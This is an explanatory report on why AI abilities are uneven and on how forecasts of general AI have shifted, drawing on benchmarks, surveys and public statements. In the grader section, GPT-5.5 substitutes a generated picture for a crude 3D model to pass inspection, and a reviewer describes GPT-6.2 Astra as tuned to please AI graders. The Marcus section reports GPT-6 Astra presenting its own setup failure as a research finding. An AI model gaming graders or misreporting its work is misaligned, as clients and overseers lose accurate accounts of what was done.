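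Some small systems need very little prior experience. CompressARC, which won third place for research papers in the 2025 competition, has no pretraining and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. ARC Prize reports that it solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built it for grid puzzles, so its design may supply some of the knowledge that other models get from data.

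## Why AI abilities remain uneven

An AI system's abilities are uneven, or "jagged" as researchers often call them, if it is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But *Claude Fable 5.2*, which compares several companies' models, reports that Astra scored 29.8% on a test of controlling simulated robots and 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects.

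Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is sharper when we compare AI with people. Most people could not solve a single problem in that tier of FrontierMath, whereas human professionals have completed every project in the Remote Labor Index.

AI's mathematical results now go well beyond tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems, averaging about three hours of heavy computing on each. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, mentions a newly announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

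The strong general factor in models' scores is consistent with uneven abilities, because factor analysis compares models only with one another. Suppose every model were excellent at algebra and poor at robotics, and the better models were slightly better at both. A single factor could then explain nearly all the variation between models, even though each model's abilities were very uneven compared with people's.

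### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, buying most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. To prevent contamination, the team published only ten of the projects.

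An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators compare this with the professional's version as a reasonable client would. They decide by majority whether the client would reject the AI's work, whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, or whether it does so and is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

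In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Evaluators judged 45.6% of the AI deliverables poor in quality and 35.7% incomplete, and some had both faults. One common failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created the index with the company Scale AI. According to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% (99 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for its previous model, Fable 5.1.

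Better harnesses account for some of the rise. For the July results, agents had a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized the work and sent it back for revision. The model also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% with similar resources, though it had a smaller budget.

The index compares AI with the freelancer who did the original project. Mazeika and colleagues do not report how often a second freelancer would have matched the first, but that figure would probably be well below 100%. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that AI is 59 points behind people.

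The scoring has weaknesses as well. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, so they could miss faults that appear only when a client uses the work. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to a client or working in a team.

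### Judging research proposals

Research requires deciding what is worth trying, as well as proving theorems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models choose between AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who were strongly confident.

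The best model, Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

These numbers are imprecise. On 92 pairs, the standard error of a score from pure guessing is about 5 points, so even Fable 5's 60% is less than two standard errors above chance. The human figure is also an estimate. A more direct comparison gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

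The answer key in *TASTE* consists of researchers' opinions, and before their discussions the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The labels also do not show which proposals would have led to better research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 1,099 proposals, but it also relies on opinions, because it uses conference reviewers' scores. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the people in *TASTE* had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models had reasoned briefly and could not search the web.

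*TASTE* measures quick judgment, and part of the models' weakness may be easy to fix. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on *TASTE* despite excelling as agents, which is some evidence that progress in agentic work does not bring progress in quick judgment.

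### Training on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning may need scores for millions of attempts. A program can check a proof or test code in seconds, with very few mistakes, but hiring architects to judge a million floor plans would be impractical. If this explanation is right, models are best at tasks that a program can check quickly and accurately.

Developers can use a second AI model as the judge, but its mistakes then shape the training. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. It was much too generous to newer ones:

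| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to catch this. Today's AI agents are still poor at using 3D software, so training with one as the judge would have rewarded the fake picture.

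For *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Kelly Hong, Greg Burnham and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their organization and graded the output as they would an employee's. They found that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every task still needed correction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that the November models did not meet the standard either.

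In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one reviewer's impression, but we would expect it from a model that learned mainly from automatic scores.

The main reason for doubt is that the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, even though no program can tell whether a client would accept an animation. Yin and colleagues' experiment with chat training also showed that a model can learn a great deal from a rating model that never sees a correct answer. An imperfect judge may be good enough for training, which depends mostly on telling better attempts from worse ones. The center's judge ranked the models almost correctly, although that does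 not show it could rank two attempts at the same floor plan. Models may therefore learn tasks that no program can check more slowly, but still learn them.

### Thin data

Models learn most about what their training data covers most. The web contains an enormous amount of code and many explanations of it, but far fewer examples of a client's brief together with the 3D files, drafts and corrections that led to an accepted design, because designers and clients keep these private.

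Models' weakness in languages with little written text is the best evidence for this explanation. Coverage also depends on what developers choose to collect. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch AI's capability index by subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Programs can check answers in both subjects, so checking alone cannot explain why the two companies' models have different strengths.

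Gaps in training data explain missing basic knowledge, such as the vocabulary of Maasai, better than they explain failures on tasks where a model already knows all the relevant facts. Models have combined techniques from their training data to solve problems that nobody had solved before, so the solutions could not have been in the data. Developers can also have models write practice material where little exists.

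### No learning after training

A new employee who is corrected remembers the correction the next month. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the software around it saves notes. Continual learning, which means learning continuously from new experience, would require repeatedly changing the parameters, which can damage abilities the model already has.

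This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test. In practice, this weakness matters most in jobs that depend on knowing particular colleagues, customers and past decisions.

Written notes can replace some of this. According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, keeping notes in files improved that model's performance at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved the older Opus 4.8's. But notes have to put a lesson into words, and a model has to find the right note at the right time, whereas an experienced editor can sense that a paragraph is too long without looking anything up.

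Poor memory also cannot explain most of the failures described above. Every project in the Remote Labor Index comes with the files it requires, and a model taking *TASTE* is given both proposals. If lasting memory were the main problem, models should do well on these self-contained tasks and fail only at longer employment, which neither test measures.

### Small errors over long tasks

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 200-step task about 13%. An agent that seems almost perfect in a short demonstration could therefore fail most long tasks.

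The calculation assumes that nobody notices the errors. If the agent checks its work and repairs nine errors out of ten, the success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* describes how an Anthropic engineer had more than 1,000 agents write, test and review code for eight days, and they produced a working operating system. That job involved far more than 100 steps, so the agents must have caught most of the errors that mattered.

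The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rates on freelance projects were flat or rose slightly with the number of hours a project had taken a person. If compounding errors were the main cause of failure, success rates should have fallen as projects got longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) also found a fairly flat curve, across tasks that take people from a few minutes to several weeks. Its survey had people with relevant job experience judge AI's work on thousands of these tasks.

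The hours a job takes a person are a poor measure of how many steps it takes an AI system, though. An image generator may need one step to make an illustration that takes an artist a day, while in July the models still could not transcribe a short piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. The flat curves show that the time a job takes people does not predict whether AI can do it, but errors could still compound, most likely in long tasks where mistakes are hard to see, such as planning a study around a false assumption.

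### Physical skill

A manual on tying knots cannot convey how hard to pull. Browning and LeCun argue that people rarely write such knowledge down, which would explain why models that excel at mathematics have been poor at controlling robots. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 83.5% on operating a computer and 27.6% on a simulated robot test.

Fable 5.2 then scored 64.9% on the same robot test. A simulator can supply unlimited practice and automatically check whether the robot picked up the cup, so a shortage of text need not hold models back for long. Real robots are harder to train because practice is slow and breaks things. A lack of physical skill also cannot explain failures in work that people do entirely on a computer, except perhaps in 3D design, where it helps to know how solid objects fit together.

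### Marcus's case that the failures are inherent

Gary Marcus has long argued that these explanations miss a deeper problem. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple neural network that learned to copy binary numbers. Its training examples were all even, so the last digit was always 0. When given 1111, it output 1110. People who see the same examples usually infer the rule "copy the input" and answer 1111. The network had learned which digits usually appeared in each position, but not a rule that applied to any number.

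*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) extends the argument to modern networks. Marcus argues that they do well on cases similar to their training data but become unreliable on others, because they do not represent rules and facts explicitly. In his view, more data widens the range of cases they can handle but does not remove the limit. He recommends hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules.

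Some recent failures look like the ones Marcus describes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch AI, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person able to design the experiment would probably have suspected a problem with the setup.

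The copying example itself is out of date. A transformer applies the same calculations at every position in its input, so it can copy a digit in a place where it has only ever seen zeros. Marcus's broader claim also has to account for how quickly other weaknesses have shrunk:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 months |
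| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3, standard harness) | Below 1% | 81.2% | 8 months |
| Slay the Spire | Struggled to win | Won over 90% of runs at base difficulty | 6 months |
| Simulated robots | 27.6% | 64.9% | One model version |

The figures for Slay the Spire come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). These examples favor the optimistic view because they include only weaknesses that shrank, but they show that failures of these particular kinds were not permanent.

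Marcus can reply that the method has changed. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counted models' use of code tools as support for hybrid systems. The reply is partly right, since a network that proposes proofs and a program that checks them form a kind of hybrid. But if every successful repair counts as a departure from the method, his claim that the method has inherent limits is little help in predicting what the next system will be unable to do.

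### Whether people are uneven too

Another reply to Marcus is that people's abilities are uneven too. A surgeon may be unable to write a program, and hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally. If AI's abilities were the standard, people would look uneven because they fold laundry very well but remember statutes poorly. Unevenness is therefore a difference between the abilities of people and AI, and need not be a defect in either.

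Uneven abilities are a practical problem because employers designed most jobs around abilities that tend to come together in people. If a job has ten parts and a system does nine of them very well, someone still has to do the tenth and often has to check the rest. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its test scores. That can change quickly once a system meets the full standard for the work. Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work.

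People's weaknesses are easier to predict than AI's. An employer can ask what someone has studied and what jobs they have done. Even experts who designed a test specifically to stay difficult for AI have misjudged how long it would do so.

### Which gaps should close first

Each proposed cause implies an order in which AI's weaknesses should disappear, and some of these orders fit the record since 2025 better than others.

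| Cause | What should improve first | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable answers | Mathematics, code, hacking and games, before design and judgment | Mostly this order, but freelance work also improved quickly |
| Thin data | Subjects with plenty of public examples | True of languages, less true of open problems and new games |
| No learning after training | Self-contained tasks, before jobs that last for months | Long jobs remain largely untested, and some self-contained tasks are still hard |
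| Compounding errors | Short tasks, before long ones | Length for people makes little difference |
| Physical skill missing from text | Computer work, before robotics | True so far, but simulated robotics is catching up fast |

*TASTE* helps separate the causes. Its tasks are short, self-contained and entirely in text, and their subject is well covered in models' training data. Compounding errors, poor memory and a lack of physical skill therefore cannot explain why models do badly on it, and a shortage of data is unlikely to. The most plausible remaining cause is the lack of a checkable answer, although a test with 92 pairs is weak evidence by itself.

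Music transcription would be a good further test. Examples are fairly scarce, but a program could turn written scores into audio and check a model's transcription against the score. If checkable answers matter most, models should master transcription soon after developers start training them on it, while their judgment of research proposals should improve more slowly. If both abilities improve at the same rate, developers have probably found a way to train on tasks that no program can check.

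## Forecasts of how general AI will become

Forecasters usually predict a year when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and many of these predictions have moved earlier since 2020. Two people who predict the same year may still expect different things, because AI could become general in at least three ways.

### Three possible outcomes

One possibility is a single system that can learn almost any task a person can, without its developers preparing it for that task. Another is a single system that does most kinds of work but has lasting gaps. A third is many specialized systems that together cover most work, with no very broad system among them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler called this last possibility "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Companies would build one service to translate contracts, another to design circuits, and others to develop new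 services on demand. Together these could automate nearly everything, though none would be generally intelligent.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Greg Brockman of OpenAI predicted that a single model would handle text, speech and images, with a thin layer of software for each use, according to the magazine R&D World. He expected AGI within a couple of years, still jagged but good enough at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI had pulled back from its video generator, Sora, because it was expensive and used a different kind of technology. Costs can therefore lead developers to merge systems as well as to split them. In the same article, Gary Marcus favors specialized systems and gives AlphaFold 3 as an example.

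Real systems may blur the distinction. As Musser notes, today's language models can call on other programs where they are weak, so users can't tell from the finished work how many systems produced it. Different observations would point to each outcome:

| Outcome | What we should see |
|---|---|
| One system that can learn almost any task | It learns unfamiliar jobs from instructions and experience, and people who look for tasks it cannot learn stop finding them |
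| A broad system with lasting gaps | The same kinds of task defeat several generations of models, although developers work hard on them |
| A collection of specialized services | The best system for each task is a separate one, and each new task needs new training or a new system |

Shane Legg of Google DeepMind has proposed a test that could reveal lasting gaps in a system's abilities. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that a system would first have to pass tests of all the cognitive tasks people typically do. Teams with full access to the system would then spend months searching for weaknesses, and it would pass if they found none. To check that the system isn't a collection of services behind one interface, the testers could also switch off the specialized parts, or invent a new job and measure how much work the developers had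 to do before the system could perform it.

Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes an "Einstein Test" proposed by Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This tests originality more than breadth. Almost every person would fail it, and so might a system that could learn any ordinary job.

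### How wording moves survey dates

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median expert they surveyed gave a 50% chance of this by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The best-known later survey is the one that Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, carried out in late 2023. Its 2,778 respondents were about 15% of the researchers it contacted. Besides the language milestones, it asked about machines replacing human work altogether. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, compare the results with those of the previous year. These are the years by which the respondents' combined forecasts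 gave a 50% chance:

| What machines can do | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2164 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the two dates from the 2023 survey makes little sense if we take the questions literally. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But respondents were told to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

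A more likely explanation is that the two wordings bring different things to mind. People may think of a list of tests when they read "every task", and of nurses, judges and plumbers when they read "every occupation". Changing the wording moved the forecast by 69 years, while the date for every task moved by only 13 years over a year that included the release of ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

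The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came before reasoning models. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys experts repeatedly and includes questions about specific events. One question was whether AI would by 2040 solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

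AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Experts who doubted that AI would do this by 2040 presumably did not expect it in 2026, although a single event cannot refute a forecast of 30%. The median expert on the panel also thought that by 2040 AI would have effects comparable to a "technology of the century", but any of the three outcomes could have effects that large.

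### Forecasting platforms

In 2020, the combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in about 2070. By early 2026, that forecast had moved to about 2033. According to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), nearly 2,000 people had contributed, and they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

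The Metaculus question has exact criteria. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges may also send images and audio;
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using suitable robot hardware;
- score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test, on the first attempt.

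MMLU and APPS date from 2020 and 2021, and leading models now do well on such tests, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about the long Turing test and the model car task. Sarma and colleagues think that platforms' dates are earlier than those in surveys because of narrow criteria like these. The robotics requirement could instead make the dates later, since a system that did all office work perfectly would not qualify if it failed the model car task.

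Prediction markets, where people bet money on events, cover other dates and particular companies. In January 2026, bettors on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, while those on Polymarket gave AGI by 2027 a 9% chance. Such percentages mean little without the rule for deciding each bet, because a market that pays out when a company announces AGI is forecasting the announcement.

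All these platform figures predate Astra's release in September 2026, so they cannot show how forecasters responded to it. Statements by individual researchers and executives since then show the shift more clearly.

### The AAAI panel on scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers, most of them academics. The society asked them how likely scaling up current AI approaches was to produce AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

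The question was about a method and had no date. A researcher who expected AGI by 2030 through some new idea could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2100. "Current approaches" was also ambiguous. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning were only months old, and some respondents may have been thinking just of larger models trained on more text.

Developments since then count against the most confident doubts. Models have gone from scoring below 1% to nearly 100% on unfamiliar games, and they have proved famous theorems. They are still neural networks that developers train on text and then by reinforcement learning. But the respondents could still be right, because models fail at ordinary professional work and developers have given them tools, memory and better harnesses as well as scaling them up. If AGI arrives, people will probably disagree about whether it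 came from scaling up the approaches used in March 2025.

### What laboratory leaders expect

The heads of AI companies mostly expect AGI before 2030. The table combines reports from The Decoder, Free Press Journal and TechBullion with two more sources. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) describes how Hassabis's estimates have changed, and Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026) describes how Musk's have changed.

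| Person | Date of statement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks within two to three years |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | AGI in five to ten years |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months |
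| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI around 2030 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | September 2026 | AI to "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years |

Some of the differences come from definitions. Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. His "full AGI", which he expects three to six years later, can also match exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. In January Hassabis used an even stricter standard, which included creativity at the level of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart and the physical control of elite athletes (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). Legg expects full AGI in about 2031 to 2034, and Hassabis's range in January was 2031 to 2036, so their forecasts were close.

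Hassabis's new range of 2028 or 2029 is therefore a large change if the definition of AGI is the same. In October Hassabis still described AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities, but not necessarily athletic abilities. Progress on AI agents was one reason for the change. Hassabis has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

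Musk's forecast dates have moved later since 2024, although they are often described as moving closer. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform people at everything between 2030 and 2040. In 2024 he forecast that AI would be smarter than any individual person by the end of 2025. By January 2026 he had moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027, and his September forecast extends to 2028. The milestones differ slightly, but for two years he has placed them about one to two years away.

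All these people lead companies that raise money on the promise of more capable AI. OpenAI also had a contractual interest in the term "AGI". Until April 2026, its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended if it reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) recounts that they now run through 2030 regardless. Brockman's statement welcoming the "AGI era" in September therefore had no effect on them. The newsletter also notes that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. GDPval was the company's closest test to the definition of AGI in its charter, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly.

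Laboratory leaders' stake in the answer does not make their forecasts wrong, and they have used models that outsiders have not seen. Their forecasts are most useful when they describe something that others can check, as Suleyman's does. The deadline for his forecast is between February and August 2027.

### What skeptics expect

In mid-2026 Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive this decade, and agreed with the strict definition that Hassabis had given in January. In August, after OpenAI announced Astra's first results in mathematics, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that enthusiasts were committing a fallacy of composition by seeing a system excel at some mathematics and concluding that it would soon excel at everything. Marcus argued that mathematics is a special case because programs can check the answers and generate unlimited practice problems.

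This is a good objection to treating a proof as evidence of general ability, but a weaker reason to expect AGI only after 2030, because AI has also improved quickly at freelance projects that no program can grade. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, has a different doubt. He told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Another doubter, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, has put AGI about ten years away.

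François Chollet, formerly one of the best-known skeptics, shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from ten years to five in August 2025, which would mean about 2030. eWeek's *AI Skeptic Slashes AGI Timeline to 5 Years* reports that he did so because models had begun to adapt to new problems during a test instead of only reapplying memorized patterns. Chollet also said that AGI has not arrived as long as people can still come up with problems that humans can solve and AI cannot.

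Since Astra's release, Chollet has commented enthusiastically but has not given a new date for AGI. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, but his co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not enough evidence to call it AGI. In September Chollet returned to a 2021 prediction that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years, and said it was "looking obvious by the day". That prediction is about how scientists will work. In a reply calling Chollet's timeline conservative, Musk turned it into a claim about AI beating every field.

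### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The clearest public test of these disagreements is a bet made on December 30, 2024, between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage is right, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he is wrong. To break even on average, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning (20,000 / 22,000). The two men added that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's.

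The bet is meant to measure what is feasible, so a task counts even if no one has built a system for it, as long as building one would take only a modest effort, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The bet is therefore partly a test of whether AI is one general system or a collection of services. It excludes physical tasks, and judges whom both men accept will decide the result.

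| Task | Nearest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | No well-known test at this standard |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | No well-known test at this standard |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts | Models write fluently but still invent facts |
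| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Nearly perfect scores on the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Praise for Astra from a legal software company, in OpenAI's announcement |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI agents have written a working operating system, but working code can have bugs |
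| Write Pulitzer-level books, with little or no human help | None known |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays, with little or no human help | None known |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, with little or no human help | Famous proofs in mathematics, which may not count as science |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | A complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

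On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. A month earlier, he had said that even five out of ten would surprise him.

The mathematics task is now the closest to success. In August Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed the task, told Marcus it was "quite safe to say" that no AI system could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In September Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) explains that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. An amendment to the bet suggests testing AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and AI must succeed on all of them. One enormous proof does not meet that condition, but it makes success by the end of 2027 look likely.

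In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. The objection is fair, since very few people could write a Pulitzer-level book and none could do all ten tasks. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as things ordinary adults can do, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most capable people can do. Even if AI does all six of the easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the hardest four. The mathematics task could be one of them, and the result may then depend on whether the judges accept a scientific discovery, book or screenplay as good enough. Brundage could therefore lose even if AI can do nearly everything that most people can.

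### The methods behind the forecasts

Forecasters who extrapolate trends assume that whatever drove past progress will continue and will eventually be enough to produce general intelligence. In 2020, for example, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, used that to estimate how much would be needed to train a comparable AI system, and projected when chip prices and budgets would make that affordable. Her median date was about 2050. Spending and efficiency grew faster than she assumed, and Sarma and colleagues report that newer data gives a date of about 2030. The method could still fail completely if general intelligence needs something that more computation does not provide.

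Changing a model's assumptions can move its date just as far in the other direction. The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 for AI that can do software development almost by itself, and July 2034 for superintelligence. In a Japanese article on the update, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, Isshiki (2026) attributes the delay of about four years to limits on electricity, data centers and chips, which the earlier model had largely left out. In October 2026, Voss presented the project's move to 2034 as a setback for AGI, but the revision long predates Astra, so it was not a reaction to it.

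Even a simple extrapolation depends on the choice of curve. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in the 13 months to November 2026. It will reach 90% around March 2028 if it keeps rising by about 3 points a month, or around September 2027 if it follows an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of successes to failures grows by the same factor each month. Both dates are wrong if the remaining projects are hard for a different reason from those AI can already do, and neither applies to work that the index leaves out.

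Another method is to list the abilities that AI lacks and judge how long each will take. In April 2026 Hassabis listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as missing. This method ties a forecast to causes of the remaining gaps, but it depends on the list being complete and on the forecaster knowing which items are hard. About a month before the Fermat proof appeared, for example, Davis thought AI was not close to formalizing mathematics in general. New gaps can also appear once people start using AI for a whole job.

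Lists work better when each item has a deadline and a clear standard. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks such predictions halfway through the year. AI had probably met one about making a game from a short prompt. It had clearly not met a harder one, which required an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play, as good as an acclaimed existing game. The forecaster consulted two AI models on both verdicts, so the scoring is not independent of the systems being judged.

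Surveys and forecasting platforms rely on human judgment and on the assumption that knowledge of the field, or skill at predicting elections and wars, carries over to an event that has never happened. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions, which found that people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. They also describe a tournament in which skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI's risks after months of discussion.

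Sarma and colleagues take some reassurance from the agreement among surveys, platforms and computing models, which have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods are not independent. Forecasters read the surveys and the models, and the same product launches influence all three.

AI systems may soon make better forecasts than people do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, AI had done significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. Many important questions about AGI are conditional, such as when it will arrive if chip supplies stay tight or if nobody solves continual learning. Good results on elections and other events that resolve within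 months also do not show that an AI forecaster can predict when AGI will arrive.
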